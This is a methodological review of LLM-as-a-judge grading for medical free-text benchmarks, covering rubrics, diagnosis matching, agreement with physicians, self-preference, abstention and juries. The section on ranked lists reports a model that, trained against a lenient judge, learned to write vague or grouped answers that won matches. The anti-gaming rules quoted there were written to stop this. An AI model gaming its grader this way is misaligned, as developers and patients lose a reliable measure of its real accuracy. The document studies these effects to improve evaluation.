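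Rules for missing detail are harder to write. *MedLoCoMo* gives 0 to an answer that is "incomplete enough to be wrong", which leaves the judge to decide how much can be missing. Under *HealMed*'s more specific rule, an omission should lose marks mainly when the missing information affects correctness, safety or interpretation, but a missing contraindication or warning sign should always lose marks.

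The epinephrine example shows how much these choices matter. The reference answer is again "Give intramuscular epinephrine immediately", and the three instructions below are invented for the comparison. The strict instruction states the two-way entailment test in words.

- Strict: accept the answer only if it contains the same information as the reference, no more and no less.
- Lenient: accept the answer if it recommends the same main treatment.
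- Clinical: accept the answer if it gives the same drug, route and timing in any wording and adds nothing wrong or unsafe.

| Answer | Strict | Lenient | Clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Inject adrenaline into the thigh muscle right away" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| B: "Give intravenous epinephrine immediately" | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| C: "Give intramuscular epinephrine 0.5 mg immediately, then lay the patient flat and call for help" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
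| C with a dose of 5 mg | Reject | Accept | Reject, if the judge knows the usual dose |

These labels come from a literal reading of the instructions, which a real model may apply more loosely. Neither judge distinguishes the dangerous answers from the good ones. The strict judge rejects them all, so its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%. The lenient judge accepts them all, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%.

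The clinical instruction works here because it names the details that matter for this question. Nobody can write such instructions by hand for thousands of questions, so a general prompt has to describe these details in general terms, for instance as differences that would change the treatment. *Medmarks* instead asks for several true-or-false labels, including whether the core answer matches, whether all the details critical to the question are present, and whether the answer makes a clearly false claim or gives unsafe guidance. If an otherwise correct answer recommends an overdose, the labels then show a matching core answer and a false or unsafe claim. The developer still has to decide whether such an answer passes.

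### Whether the judge may use its own medical knowledge

*MediQAl* (2025), a French benchmark, instructs its judge to "never rely on your own medical knowledge or external resources", but also, in the same prompt, to consider clinical correctness and patient safety. Taken literally, these instructions conflict, because a judge without medical knowledge could not know that adrenaline is epinephrine or that 5 mg is an overdose. Still, the ban is sensibly meant to stop the judge from replacing the expert's answer with its own opinion, and it holds every candidate to the same standard.

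By contrast, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) uses a judge chosen for its medical knowledge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The team concluded that the judge needs extensive medical knowledge because the open questions were converted from multiple-choice ones, so the original answer may not be the only correct one. The judge's kappa with medical experts was 0.649, and a senior physician then reviewed 74 cases with inconsistent judgments. Choosing a knowledgeable judge evidently did not ensure that it used its knowledge. The experts had focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while LLM judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference and often missed answers that were off target.

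A reference-free judge is given only the question and the candidate answer, so it relies entirely on its own knowledge. It needs no expert-written answers, is unaffected by errors in an answer key, and can assess advice on subjects that a reference never mentions. But it has no reference to correct its mistakes, and it may share the generator's factual errors. In Yim's study of skin and wound questions, the 2024 judges agreed much less with physicians without a reference.

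*HealMed* uses both approaches in one prompt, which asks the judge for five scores from 1 to 5. The judge rates completeness and alignment against the reference answer, and clinical consensus, appropriateness and safety independently of it. Medical experts scored 45 of the same answers in each of three languages. In Thai, the judge's average was within 0.13 points of the experts' on every criterion. In Chinese and Japanese, it gave lower scores than the experts did. The gap was largest on alignment with the reference, at 0.62 points in Chinese and 1.04 in Japanese, compared with 0.29 and 0.62 on clinical consensus. The judge seems to have penalized departures from the reference that the experts thought harmless, although the prompt warns against this.

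The comparison does not prove that reference-free scoring is better, because a judge can match the experts' average and still misjudge individual answers. The judge also gave all five scores in a single reply with the reference in view, so the reference may have influenced the three reference-free scores.

A reference-based judge can work well for comparing models. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, wrote questions about patients' hospital discharge summaries and had medical experts check every answer. They used GPT-5.4 to grade free-text replies from 23 models against these answers and left it out of the comparison. Across the models, free-text scores correlated at 0.948 with accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions. However, the models' multiple-choice accuracy on the full benchmark ranged from 43% to 98%, and even a crude scorer can rank models that far apart.

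### Choosing the labels

Binary labels are the easiest to check because each verdict either matches the physician's or doesn't, and sensitivity and specificity can be calculated directly. *MedLoCoMo* tried several models as judges on its short answers and found their 0-or-1 decisions completely consistent, as expected for such a constrained task. Human review agreed with the decisions.

Binary labels work less well when many answers are partly right. *ClinicalBench* (2026) asks questions that span a patient's hospital admissions, and a physician marked the same answers by a strict and a lenient standard. On questions about what had changed, one system scored 0% by the strict standard and 46.7% by the lenient one. If a judge's prompt does not say how to label a partial answer, the reported accuracy could fall anywhere between the strict and lenient scores.

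A third label for partial answers keeps information that a binary label loses, and a scale with more steps keeps more. A developer can later convert graded scores to pass or fail at any cut-off, but cannot recover grades from binary labels. Neighboring grades are hard to tell apart, however, so studies often count near misses as agreement. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes reports on rare diseases, compared its judge with clinicians on a ten-point scale and counted scores up to two points apart as agreeing. For factuality, 23 of 30 pairs (77%) agreed by this rule. Two raters who picked scores at random would agree on 44% of pairs, or on 76% if both used only scores from 6 to 10. The study's weighted kappa of 0.74, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, is much better evidence that the judge agreed with the clinicians.

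The same study also had a binary item for hallucination. Both raters passed all 30 outputs, so they agreed perfectly, but this doesn't show whether the judge would have caught an invented fact.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from teams of specialists, argues that researchers should validate a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that rates completeness well may rate safety poorly. Averaging the criteria can hide a very low score on one of them. In *HealMed*, an answer with 5 on four criteria and 1 for safety would get an overall score of 4.2. *HealMed* also reports the share of answers that scored 2 or less for safety, which would include this one.

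An "abstain" label, like the one Philipp and colleagues gave their physicians, lets a judge decline cases it has no basis to decide. The benchmark then needs a rule for those cases. Dropping them changes which answers the score covers, and counting them as wrong lowers the generator's score because the judge was uncertain.

### Reasoning before the verdict, and the output format

An LLM writes its reply one token at a time, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. *MediQAl* therefore has the judge compare the two answers, explain its assessment and then give a rating from 1 to 10. *MedLoCoMo* has the judge give only a score. Li and colleagues associate step-by-step reasoning in the prompt with more transparent and less variable judgments. The order matters less with reasoning models such as o3, which reason before writing the visible reply.

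A program must also be able to read the judge's reply. *MediQAl* requires the word "Rating" followed by a number in double brackets. *MedLoCoMo* requires JSON, a standard format of named fields, with exactly one judgment per question identifier, so that a program can match scores to answers when the judge grades several at once. *HealMed* has the judge justify each of its five scores, so a physician can see why an answer lost marks.

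### Matching a diagnosis

Diagnosis matching is a good test of these choices, because the reference is usually a short phrase and clinicians name diseases in many ways. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft AI study, introduces the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. In each one, a model or physician starts from a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3, given the full case file, then judges that diagnosis against the published one.

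Physicians wrote the judge's five-point rubric, which compares the two diagnoses by disease, cause, site in the body, specificity and completeness. The table summarizes the rubric and adds invented examples for the reference "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*", a bacterial infection of the heart's inner lining or valves.

| Score | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Identical or more specific, with only directly related additions | "*Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis of the mitral valve", if the case file confirms the valve |
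| 4 | Right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong, and largely the same management | "Bacterial endocarditis" |
| 3 | Right general category, but a major error in cause, site or specificity, or an unrelated diagnosis beside the right one | "Fungal endocarditis" |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common | "Mitral regurgitation", a leaking valve that endocarditis can cause |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | "Migraine" |

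A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would stay largely the same. Like Bulian's, the definition works in one direction, since a more specific diagnosis passes. It also discourages hedging, because a correct diagnosis listed with an unrelated one scores 3 and fails.

The benchmark's accuracy figures therefore depend on the line between 3 and 4, which is not always clear. Nori's team writes that "bacterial endocarditis" and a diagnosis that also names *Staphylococcus aureus* could lead to identical treatment decisions. But the choice of antibiotic depends on the bacterium, so another physician could reasonably give the vaguer diagnosis a 3.

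To check the judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 56 diagnoses from the team's most accurate system and 56 from human physicians. The graders and the judge disagreed about pass or fail on five of the 112, and in four of those five the graders thought the judge was too strict. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. Since there were so few disagreements, kappa was probably lower for the system mainly because few of its diagnoses were wrong, rather than because the judge graded them less accurately. The sample is small and the graders worked for the developer, but errors at this rate could not explain the study's main result, that the system diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly and generalist physicians about 20%.

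In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built CPC-Bench from the same journal's case conferences, in which an expert reasons through a patient's case before colleagues. For the main diagnostic task, a model reads the opening presentation of each of 377 cases and lists ten possible diagnoses in order. GPT-4.1 then decides whether the final diagnosis is on the list, and at which rank. A program takes this reference diagnosis from the last section of the article whose heading includes "diagnosis".

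Buckley's team tested the judge on 1,467 lists that three physicians had marked for earlier studies. Its accuracy was 86% and its F1 was 89%. Agreement with physicians was higher in Microsoft's check, but that judge read only one diagnosis and had the case file to help. Buckley's judge read ten diagnoses, so it had ten chances to accept a near miss.

Extracting the diagnoses can add errors. The team's system, CaBot, writes its diagnostic reasoning as an essay, and a second LLM has to pull out up to ten diagnoses before the judge can score them. The other models list their diagnoses directly, so only CaBot can lose marks because the extractor missed one.

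CPC-Bench also grades proposed tests from 0 to 2. A plan gets 2 if it matches or includes all the tests that doctors performed, 1 if it is different but would have helped to find the diagnosis, and 0 if it would not have helped. GPT-4.1's scores agreed with physicians' on 84% of 112 plans. A plan that includes all the real tests gets full marks however many others it adds, so the rubric rewards a model for ordering too many tests.

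*Diagnosing Before the Answer* compares an LLM judge directly with word-overlap metrics. A physician scored 400 diagnosis lists from one model on the judge's five-point scale, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores correlated with the physician's at 0.74, versus 0.53 for the best word-overlap metric, ROUGE-1 recall on the main diagnosis alone. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer outscores a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.91 for the judge and 0.78 for ROUGE.

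Many patients have several diagnoses, so a judge has to match the predicted diagnoses to the recorded ones. In *EarlyDx* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B pairs them one to one and returns the number of pairs, which gives precision and recall as in claim-based scoring. The one-to-one rule stops a vague prediction from being counted more than once. If the record lists heart failure, atrial fibrillation and pneumonia, a prediction of "heart disease" can match at most one.

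The team had a second model repeat the count for 6,975 pairs of lists. The two counts were identical in 89.7% of cases and differed by at most one in 99.9%, but the resulting F1 scores correlated at only 0.81. The lists are probably so short that one match changes F1 a lot. With three diagnoses on each side, going from one match to two raises F1 from 0.33 to 0.67. In a manual review of 100 cases, the judge's count was right in 94.

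### Ranked lists and answers written to win a match

When a model ranks several answers by likelihood, a benchmark can give more credit for a correct answer near the top. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank. The score for each question is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, or 0 if there is none, and the benchmark averages these scores. If the correct answer is first on one question, third on the next and missing on another, the result is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44.

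*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1-mini to find the first answer in a numbered list that matches the reference. The judge sees the reference and the list, but not the question. It reasons briefly, then replies with the matching answer's number or "NO_MATCH".

Most of the prompt consists of 14 rules against gaming. Each rank must contain exactly one answer. A rank is invalid if it contains alternatives, a string of synonyms ("MI heart attack myocardial infarction"), or a term as broad as "infection" when the reference is more specific. The judge must also reject lists whose lower-ranked answers look deliberately bad, as if to make the first look better.

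The team needed such rules because it also used the judge to train a model, rewarding the model for each match. The model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 48.68% when trained with the full judge prompt, but 26.19% when trained with a short one. With the short prompt, the model learned to write vague or grouped answers, which the lenient judge rewarded in training but the judge with the full prompt rejected in the final test. The short prompt dropped the request for reasoning along with the rules, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

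The rules can also reject honest answers. Answer C would probably fail because its dose and follow-up steps make it too long or count as several answers. "MI (heart attack)" could fail for repeating itself, though patients would find the repetition helpful. Two of the rules conflict. When several ranks hold nearly the same answer, one rule has the judge return the first valid rank, while another makes such repetition invalid. A benchmark needs these rules less if the models it tests were never trained against its judge, and the rules lower its sensitivity.

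### Grading a consultation template item by item

The items in a specialist consultation template have no single right order, so McCoy and colleagues used o3 to compare every item in the expert's template with every item in the generated one. Unlike the grader in *EarlyDx*, this one matches each expert item separately, so one broad generated item, such as "all imaging results", could satisfy several specific requests.

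To develop the grader, the team first had either o3 or GPT-4.1 grade a random sample of 40 templates, and three blinded physicians reviewed the matches. A match was full if the generated item was clinically equivalent to the expert's or contained everything in it. The physicians rated 77.1% of o3's matches as full and 1.2% as mistaken, compared with 71.7% and 7% for GPT-4.1. The team chose o3, revised its prompt repeatedly, and tested the final version on 20 new templates. Testing on new templates matters because a prompt can come to fit the examples used to improve it.

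Reviewing the matches can only show whether o3 was too lenient. To check whether it was also too strict, the team manually compared each expert item that o3 had left unmatched with every item in the generated template. In the final test, only one of the 56 unmatched items had a match that o3 had missed.

The physicians gave the same rating 86.9% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.612 by Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa for several raters, and 0.904 by Gwet's AC1. Nearly all the ratings were "full match", which lowers alpha, as it does kappa, but has less effect on AC1.

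Before the main test, an optimization program also used an o3 grader's scores on 20 templates to rewrite each generator's prompt over several rounds. The final prompts were therefore adapted to the kind of judge that later scored the generators on the other 125 conditions. One of those generators was o3, which had the highest coverage. The physicians found few mistaken matches, so favoritism can have had little effect on the scores if the templates they checked are typical.

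## Agreement studies: how closely LLM judges match physicians

Physicians often disagree about free-text answers, so an LLM judge's agreement with them means little unless researchers also measure how well the physicians agree with one another. If the two kinds of agreement aren't measured the same way, a mediocre judge can look as good as a physician.

### Comparing a judge with one physician

Philipp and colleagues made this comparison for MedQADE, their German benchmark. Its 3,800 questions come from Ankizin, a collection of flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each question is a sentence with one gap. In December 2025, five models were told to fill each gap with only the missing term, which produced 19,000 short answers. In February and March 2026, nine LLMs judged these answers. Like the panel of ten physicians, they could label an answer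 correct or incorrect, or abstain. The judges were the five models that had written the answers, two more Gemini models (3 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite), and two versions of GPT-5.4 (Mini and Nano).

Each judge received the question, all five candidate answers at once, and nearly the same guidelines as the physicians. The reference answer was again only guidance, so the judges needed some medical knowledge. All nine were small or fast models run at their lowest reasoning settings, so a larger model that reasoned for longer might do better.

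The team scored each judge against the physicians' majority verdict, which is more reliable than any one physician's. The physicians' pairwise kappa of 0.612, from the 200 questions that all ten rated, is therefore the wrong standard for a judge. Suppose that each physician labels 90% of answers correctly and that their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then give the same label to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. The majority of the other nine is almost always right, so one physician matches it about 90% of the time, which is eight points higher even though the physician's accuracy is the same.

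Philipp's team therefore calculated a leave-one-out reference. They measured how well each of the ten physicians agreed with the majority verdict of the other nine, then averaged the results.

| Rater | Cohen's kappa with the majority | Identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| One physician (leave-one-out average) | 0.709 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0% |
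| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa of 0.616 is well below the leave-one-out reference of 0.709, although it would look as good as a physician's if compared with the pairwise figure of 0.612. Only Gemini 3 Flash comes close to the leave-one-out reference.

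Physicians and judges are still scored slightly differently in this comparison. When the ten physicians split five to five, there is no majority, so the team left the answer out of the judges' scores. The answer counts against every physician, because each is compared with the other nine, who favor the opposite label five to four. The physicians reached no majority on 21 of the 1,000 answers. If all of those were ties, removing them would raise the physicians' average agreement from 88.3% to about 90%. Abstentions, by contrast, favor the physicians, who could skip an answer, whereas Gemini 3 Flash labeled every answer, including the hardest.

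The 200-question sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Flash's kappa runs from 0.619 to 0.754 and overlaps the physicians' interval, but Philipp and colleagues point out that overlap does not establish equivalence. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of discharge summaries for 30 patients, uses a stricter method. It calculates a leave-one-out reference from seven physicians and tests whether its jury's kappa is worse than theirs by more than a 10% margin set in advance.

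The margin matters. If it means 0.10 on the kappa scale, a judge in MedQADE would have to be reliably above 0.609, and Gemini 3 Flash would just pass. If it means a tenth of the physicians' own kappa, the threshold is 0.638 and Gemini 3 Flash would fail. (This is a rough check, since a proper test would use the difference between the two kappas.)

Combining judges did not help. The team took a majority vote within every group of one, three, five or seven of the seven stronger judges, 64 groups in all. The best group had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the team chose and scored the group on the same 200 questions, which favors it.

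### Judges that grade their own answers

MedQADE tested for self-preference because five of its judges had also written answers. For each answer, it took the judge's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and subtracted the average verdict of the judges from other model families. If GPT-5 Nano accepts one of its own answers, as do four of the six judges outside the GPT family, the difference is 1 − 0.67, or +0.33.

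Four of the five judges were more generous to their own answers than the outside judges were, by an average of 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4.4 points harsher. Judges also favored answers from other models in their family in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These differences are large enough to change a ranking, since the two best generators by the physicians' verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, were only 9.4 points apart.

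The figures do not show why the judges were generous. A judge that is lenient towards everyone would also score its own answers above the outside judges' average, and the team's formula does not subtract general leniency. Some of the outside judges were weak and may have wrongly rejected answers. A model may also repeat its own mistake, since one that fills the gap with a wrong term will probably accept that term as a judge, even without recognizing the answer as its own. Comparing each judge with the physicians, on its own answers and on other models' answers, would separate these explanations better.

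### Judges that never abstain

Philipp's team sorted the questions into four groups by the physicians' average difficulty rating. The groups are rough because the physicians agreed poorly on difficulty. The median physician's abstention rate rose from 2.7% in the easiest group to 13.7% in the hardest, where a quarter of the physicians abstained on more than 41% of the answers. Judging by the author list, eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, but the flashcards cover much more of medicine.

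The two judges that agreed most closely with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. The two weakest judges abstained most, Gemma 3 4B on 6.4% of answers and Qwen3-4B on 4.2%, but neither rate rose steadily with difficulty. GPT-5 Nano's rate rose steadily from 0.08% to 1.38%, but the higher figure is only 11 of the 800 hardest answers.

A neurologist may lack the expertise to judge an answer more often than a model trained on all of medicine, so an LLM judge can be right not to abstain. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians on about 12% of answers, and its output did not indicate which ones a person should check. More abstentions would help only if the judge abstained mostly on answers it would otherwise get wrong, which the study did not test.

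### Rubrics: HealthBench and MedHELM

Answers longer than a word or two are harder to label as correct or incorrect. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, and 262 took part in the project. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

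The advice on peanut allergy from the discussion of claim-based scores shows how this differs from counting claims. The rubric below is invented.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises carrying two epinephrine pens | +8 | Yes |
| Advises seeing an allergist | +5 | Yes |
| Advises returning to the hospital if symptoms come back | +7 | No |
| Suggests another drug before epinephrine when the throat swells | −10 | Yes |

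The answer earns 3 of 20 points, or 15%. Claim recall gave it 75% because recall doesn't penalize harmful additions. A rubric can deduct points for them if its author anticipated them. The rubric score also depends heavily on individual verdicts. If the judge missed the last item, the score would rise to 65%.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, report HealthBench's agreement figures as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". A judge therefore cannot score well by always choosing the more common label, and one that chose by coin toss would score about 0.5 or slightly less. Macro F1 ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the judge and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with each other, but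 at the low end of the range, agreement between physicians was little better than a coin toss would produce.

Agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion also does not show that the criterion is good. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse replies. They argue that such replies may suit a chatbot that advises patients on its own, but not an assistant that works alongside a clinician.

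Bedi's team built MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, 13 of which require free-text answers. A jury of three LLMs, all leading models in early 2025, scores those answers on a rubric written for each benchmark, and MedHELM averages the three scores. The team compared the jury's scores with clinicians' scores on 31 items from ACI-Bench, which tests clinical note writing, and 25 from MEDIQA-QA, which contains answers to health questions. The table gives the intraclass correlations.

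| Scorer | Both sets | ACI-Bench | MEDIQA-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM jury | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury matches clinicians' judgment better than the older metrics do and can validly stand in for clinicians. The jury does rank above the older metrics in the combined column, but there are too few data to support either conclusion. The 95% interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did worse than ROUGE-L and the clinicians on ACI-Bench, and slightly worse than BERTScore on MEDIQA-QA.

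Two steps in the calculation also make the jury look better. The team first put each rater's scores on a common scale, which removes any consistent strictness or leniency. They then used the form of the coefficient that describes the average of several raters, which is always higher than the coefficient for a single rater. With two raters, a coefficient of 0.47 for the average corresponds to about 0.31 for a single rater.

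### A jury for hospital diagnoses

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used a jury because they had more than 10,000 scores to assign. They tested ten LLMs on patient records, including scans, laboratory results and notes, from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Johannesburg. For each of 300 patients, a panel of two specialists studied the record and agreed on a diagnosis. The panel then scored one randomly chosen LLM's answer from 1 to 5 on each of four scales: diagnosis, differential (the list of alternative diagnoses), reasoning and patient safety.

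The jury consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. They were given the panel's reference and the LLM's output, but not the patient's record or the name of the model that produced the output. A second panel of physicians rescored 30 of the outputs under almost the same conditions to provide a human comparison. The table shows how well the jury and the second panel each agreed with the first panels.

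| Scale | Spearman, jury | Spearman, second panel | Kappa, jury | Kappa, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Differential | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

By rank correlation, the jury agreed with the first panels much better than other physicians did. But the second panel's figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 cases, and its correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about 0 to nearly 0.7. The gap is also much smaller by kappa, probably because the jury was about one point stricter than the panels on average, which lowers kappa but not rank correlation.

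The team corrected for the jury's strictness with isotonic regression, which finds the best conversion from the jury's marks to the panels' marks that never reverses their order. The corrected marks match the panels' on average but are closer together, because low marks rise while the maximum stays at 5. The gap between the best and worst LLM shrank from 29% to 13%.

The three jury members ranked the ten models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.89 between any two members. Each put GPT-5.1 first and the hospital's own recorded diagnoses last. Their scores for single cases were less consistent. When each member scored the same three diagnoses 30 times, some gave 3 and 4 equally often.

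None of the three showed a systematic preference for its own diagnoses, unlike most of the MedQADE judges. The three were larger models and had less opportunity for favoritism. Because they did not see the patient's record, they could only compare the output with the panel's reference, and could not work out the diagnosis again and repeat their own mistakes.

### Answers of several paragraphs

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for physicians to rate long answers, as a whole or sentence by sentence. It used 100 patient questions from K-QA, each with one answer by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians rated the answers, three per answer. They rated each answer once as a whole and once by individual sentences, with up to six sentences per answer.

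| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The physicians agreed more on correctness when they rated single sentences instead of whole answers, since a reader can often check correctness one statement at a time. Rating single sentences lowered their agreement on relevance, which depends on the rest of the answer. With either method, they agreed poorly on whether an answer communicates risks, because judging that requires deciding what the answer should have mentioned.

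As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another, and sometimes more closely. Its agreement was lower on communication of risks. Instructing it to rate by sentence did not consistently improve agreement.

The result for correctness is weaker than it sounds because almost all the sentences in these answers were correct, with average ratings of 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. A judge that always said "correct" would also have agreed with the physicians most of the time. The agreement measure, Randolph's kappa, doesn't adjust for this. It treats guessing raters as equally likely to choose any label, so with three labels it sets chance agreement at one third, however common each label is. A study needs a good number of wrong answers to show that a judge can find them.

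The study also shows that physicians' ratings can be biased. When they rated whole answers for correctness, they gave other physicians' answers 0.78, GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. When they rated sentences, the physicians' answers rose to 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook length for quality, since the physicians' answers were the shortest. A judge that reproduced these ratings perfectly would therefore rank the physicians' answers last on correctness when scoring whole answers and first when scoring sentences.

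The physicians took nearly twice as long to rate an answer sentence by sentence as to rate it whole, averaging 460 seconds instead of 239. Rating three randomly chosen sentences gave nearly the same results as rating six, with a correlation above 0.8, and took about as long as rating the whole answer. Sampling therefore saves time when collecting labels to compare models, but it can miss the one sentence with the wrong dose.

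### Agreement by criterion and by task

*AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion and includes one of the newest comparisons between a judge and physicians. Six physicians rated AI-written second opinions on published cases, scoring each criterion from 0 to 3. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A search program used one set of cases to rewrite the judge's instructions for each criterion, and the team tested the new instructions on different cases. The table gives the judge's average error, in points, on the test cases.

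| Criterion | Best starting instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the facts of the case | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Justification of tests and treatment | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Clinical safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Quality of the final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

If the physicians had used all four marks equally often, a judge that always answered 2 would be off by 1 point on average. The LLM judge did no better than that on safety, and worse on the final conclusion. Part of its error may come from a penalty included in the measure rather than from the marks. The sample is also tiny. The averages in this table are fractions that fit only six or nine ratings per criterion, so even the large improvement on facts is uncertain.

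*AI Consilium* cites two other 2026 studies with similar results. Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped little. Shi and colleagues found that ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

Two 2026 reviews show how agreement varies across the field. The larger, by Li and colleagues, covers 134 studies and summarizes those that reported one of three common measures.

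| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identical verdicts | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These medians probably overstate how well the typical judge agrees with experts, since they come from a minority of the studies, and researchers whose judge agreed badly with experts are more likely to change the judge than to publish the result. The high values tend to come from narrow tasks with explicit criteria. Agreement was 89% when judges checked 13,290 single statements in hospital summaries, but 73% on replies in mental-health counseling. Percent agreement and kappa are also not interchangeable. In one study, the labels were identical on 80% of items but kappa was only 0.59, because one label was much more common than the others.

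Agreement also depends on how a study combines its experts' answers. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) reports a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A judge can often match at least one expert by chance. Suppose three experts answer yes or no and are unanimous on 60% of items. On the other 40%, any verdict matches at least one of them. A judge that tossed a coin would therefore agree with at least one expert on 70% of items (all of the 40% and half of the 60%) and with the majority on 50%.

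The smaller review, which reports the HealthBench figures, covers 49 studies and gives agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on benchmark tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The downward trend is plausible, but the ranges mix different statistics. The lower end of the last range appears to be MedHELM's intraclass correlation and the upper end HealthBench's macro F1, and neither is on the same scale as a share of identical labels. In addition, MedHELM's jury was scoring notes and answers to health questions, which are not the most complex kind of reasoning.

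The same review is more reliable in its counts of how researchers validated their judges. Of the 49 studies, 13 used no human raters, and the other 36 used a median of three. Most studies (73.5%) did not test the judge for any bias. Three tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, two tested for self-preference, and one tested whether answer length affected the verdict. None tested whether the judge's scores stayed the same over time. Four in ten did not publish the judge's prompt, so nobody else can repeat those studies exactly.

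### Errors that agreement does not reveal

Agreement with physicians measures correctness only as far as the physicians are correct. If each physician labels 90% of answers correctly, a judge that never makes a mistake agrees with any one of them only 90% of the time. Comparing the judge with the majority vote of a large panel helps if the physicians make different mistakes, but people with similar training may make the same ones. A judge that correctly applied a new guideline would score lower if the panel was still following the old one. Once a judge's agreement reaches the leave-one-out reference, agreement alone cannot show whether the judge is as good as the physicians, better, or wrong in different places.

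The South African study has some evidence that this happens. Its most senior specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the LLMs' diagnoses disagreed most with those of the first panels. Bassett and colleagues take the specialists' verdicts as evidence that the LLMs collectively outperformed the panels. Where a panel was wrong and an LLM was right, a jury member that faithfully compared the LLM's diagnosis with the reference would give it a low mark. The 20 cases do not show how often the panels were wrong overall, because the team chose them for maximal disagreement.

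Reviewing only the disagreements is a sensible use of expensive experts, but it can only raise the judge's measured accuracy. Some disagreements will turn out to be the physicians' mistakes, while answers that the judge and the physicians both labeled wrongly are never reviewed. A fair check also needs a random sample of the answers on which they agreed.

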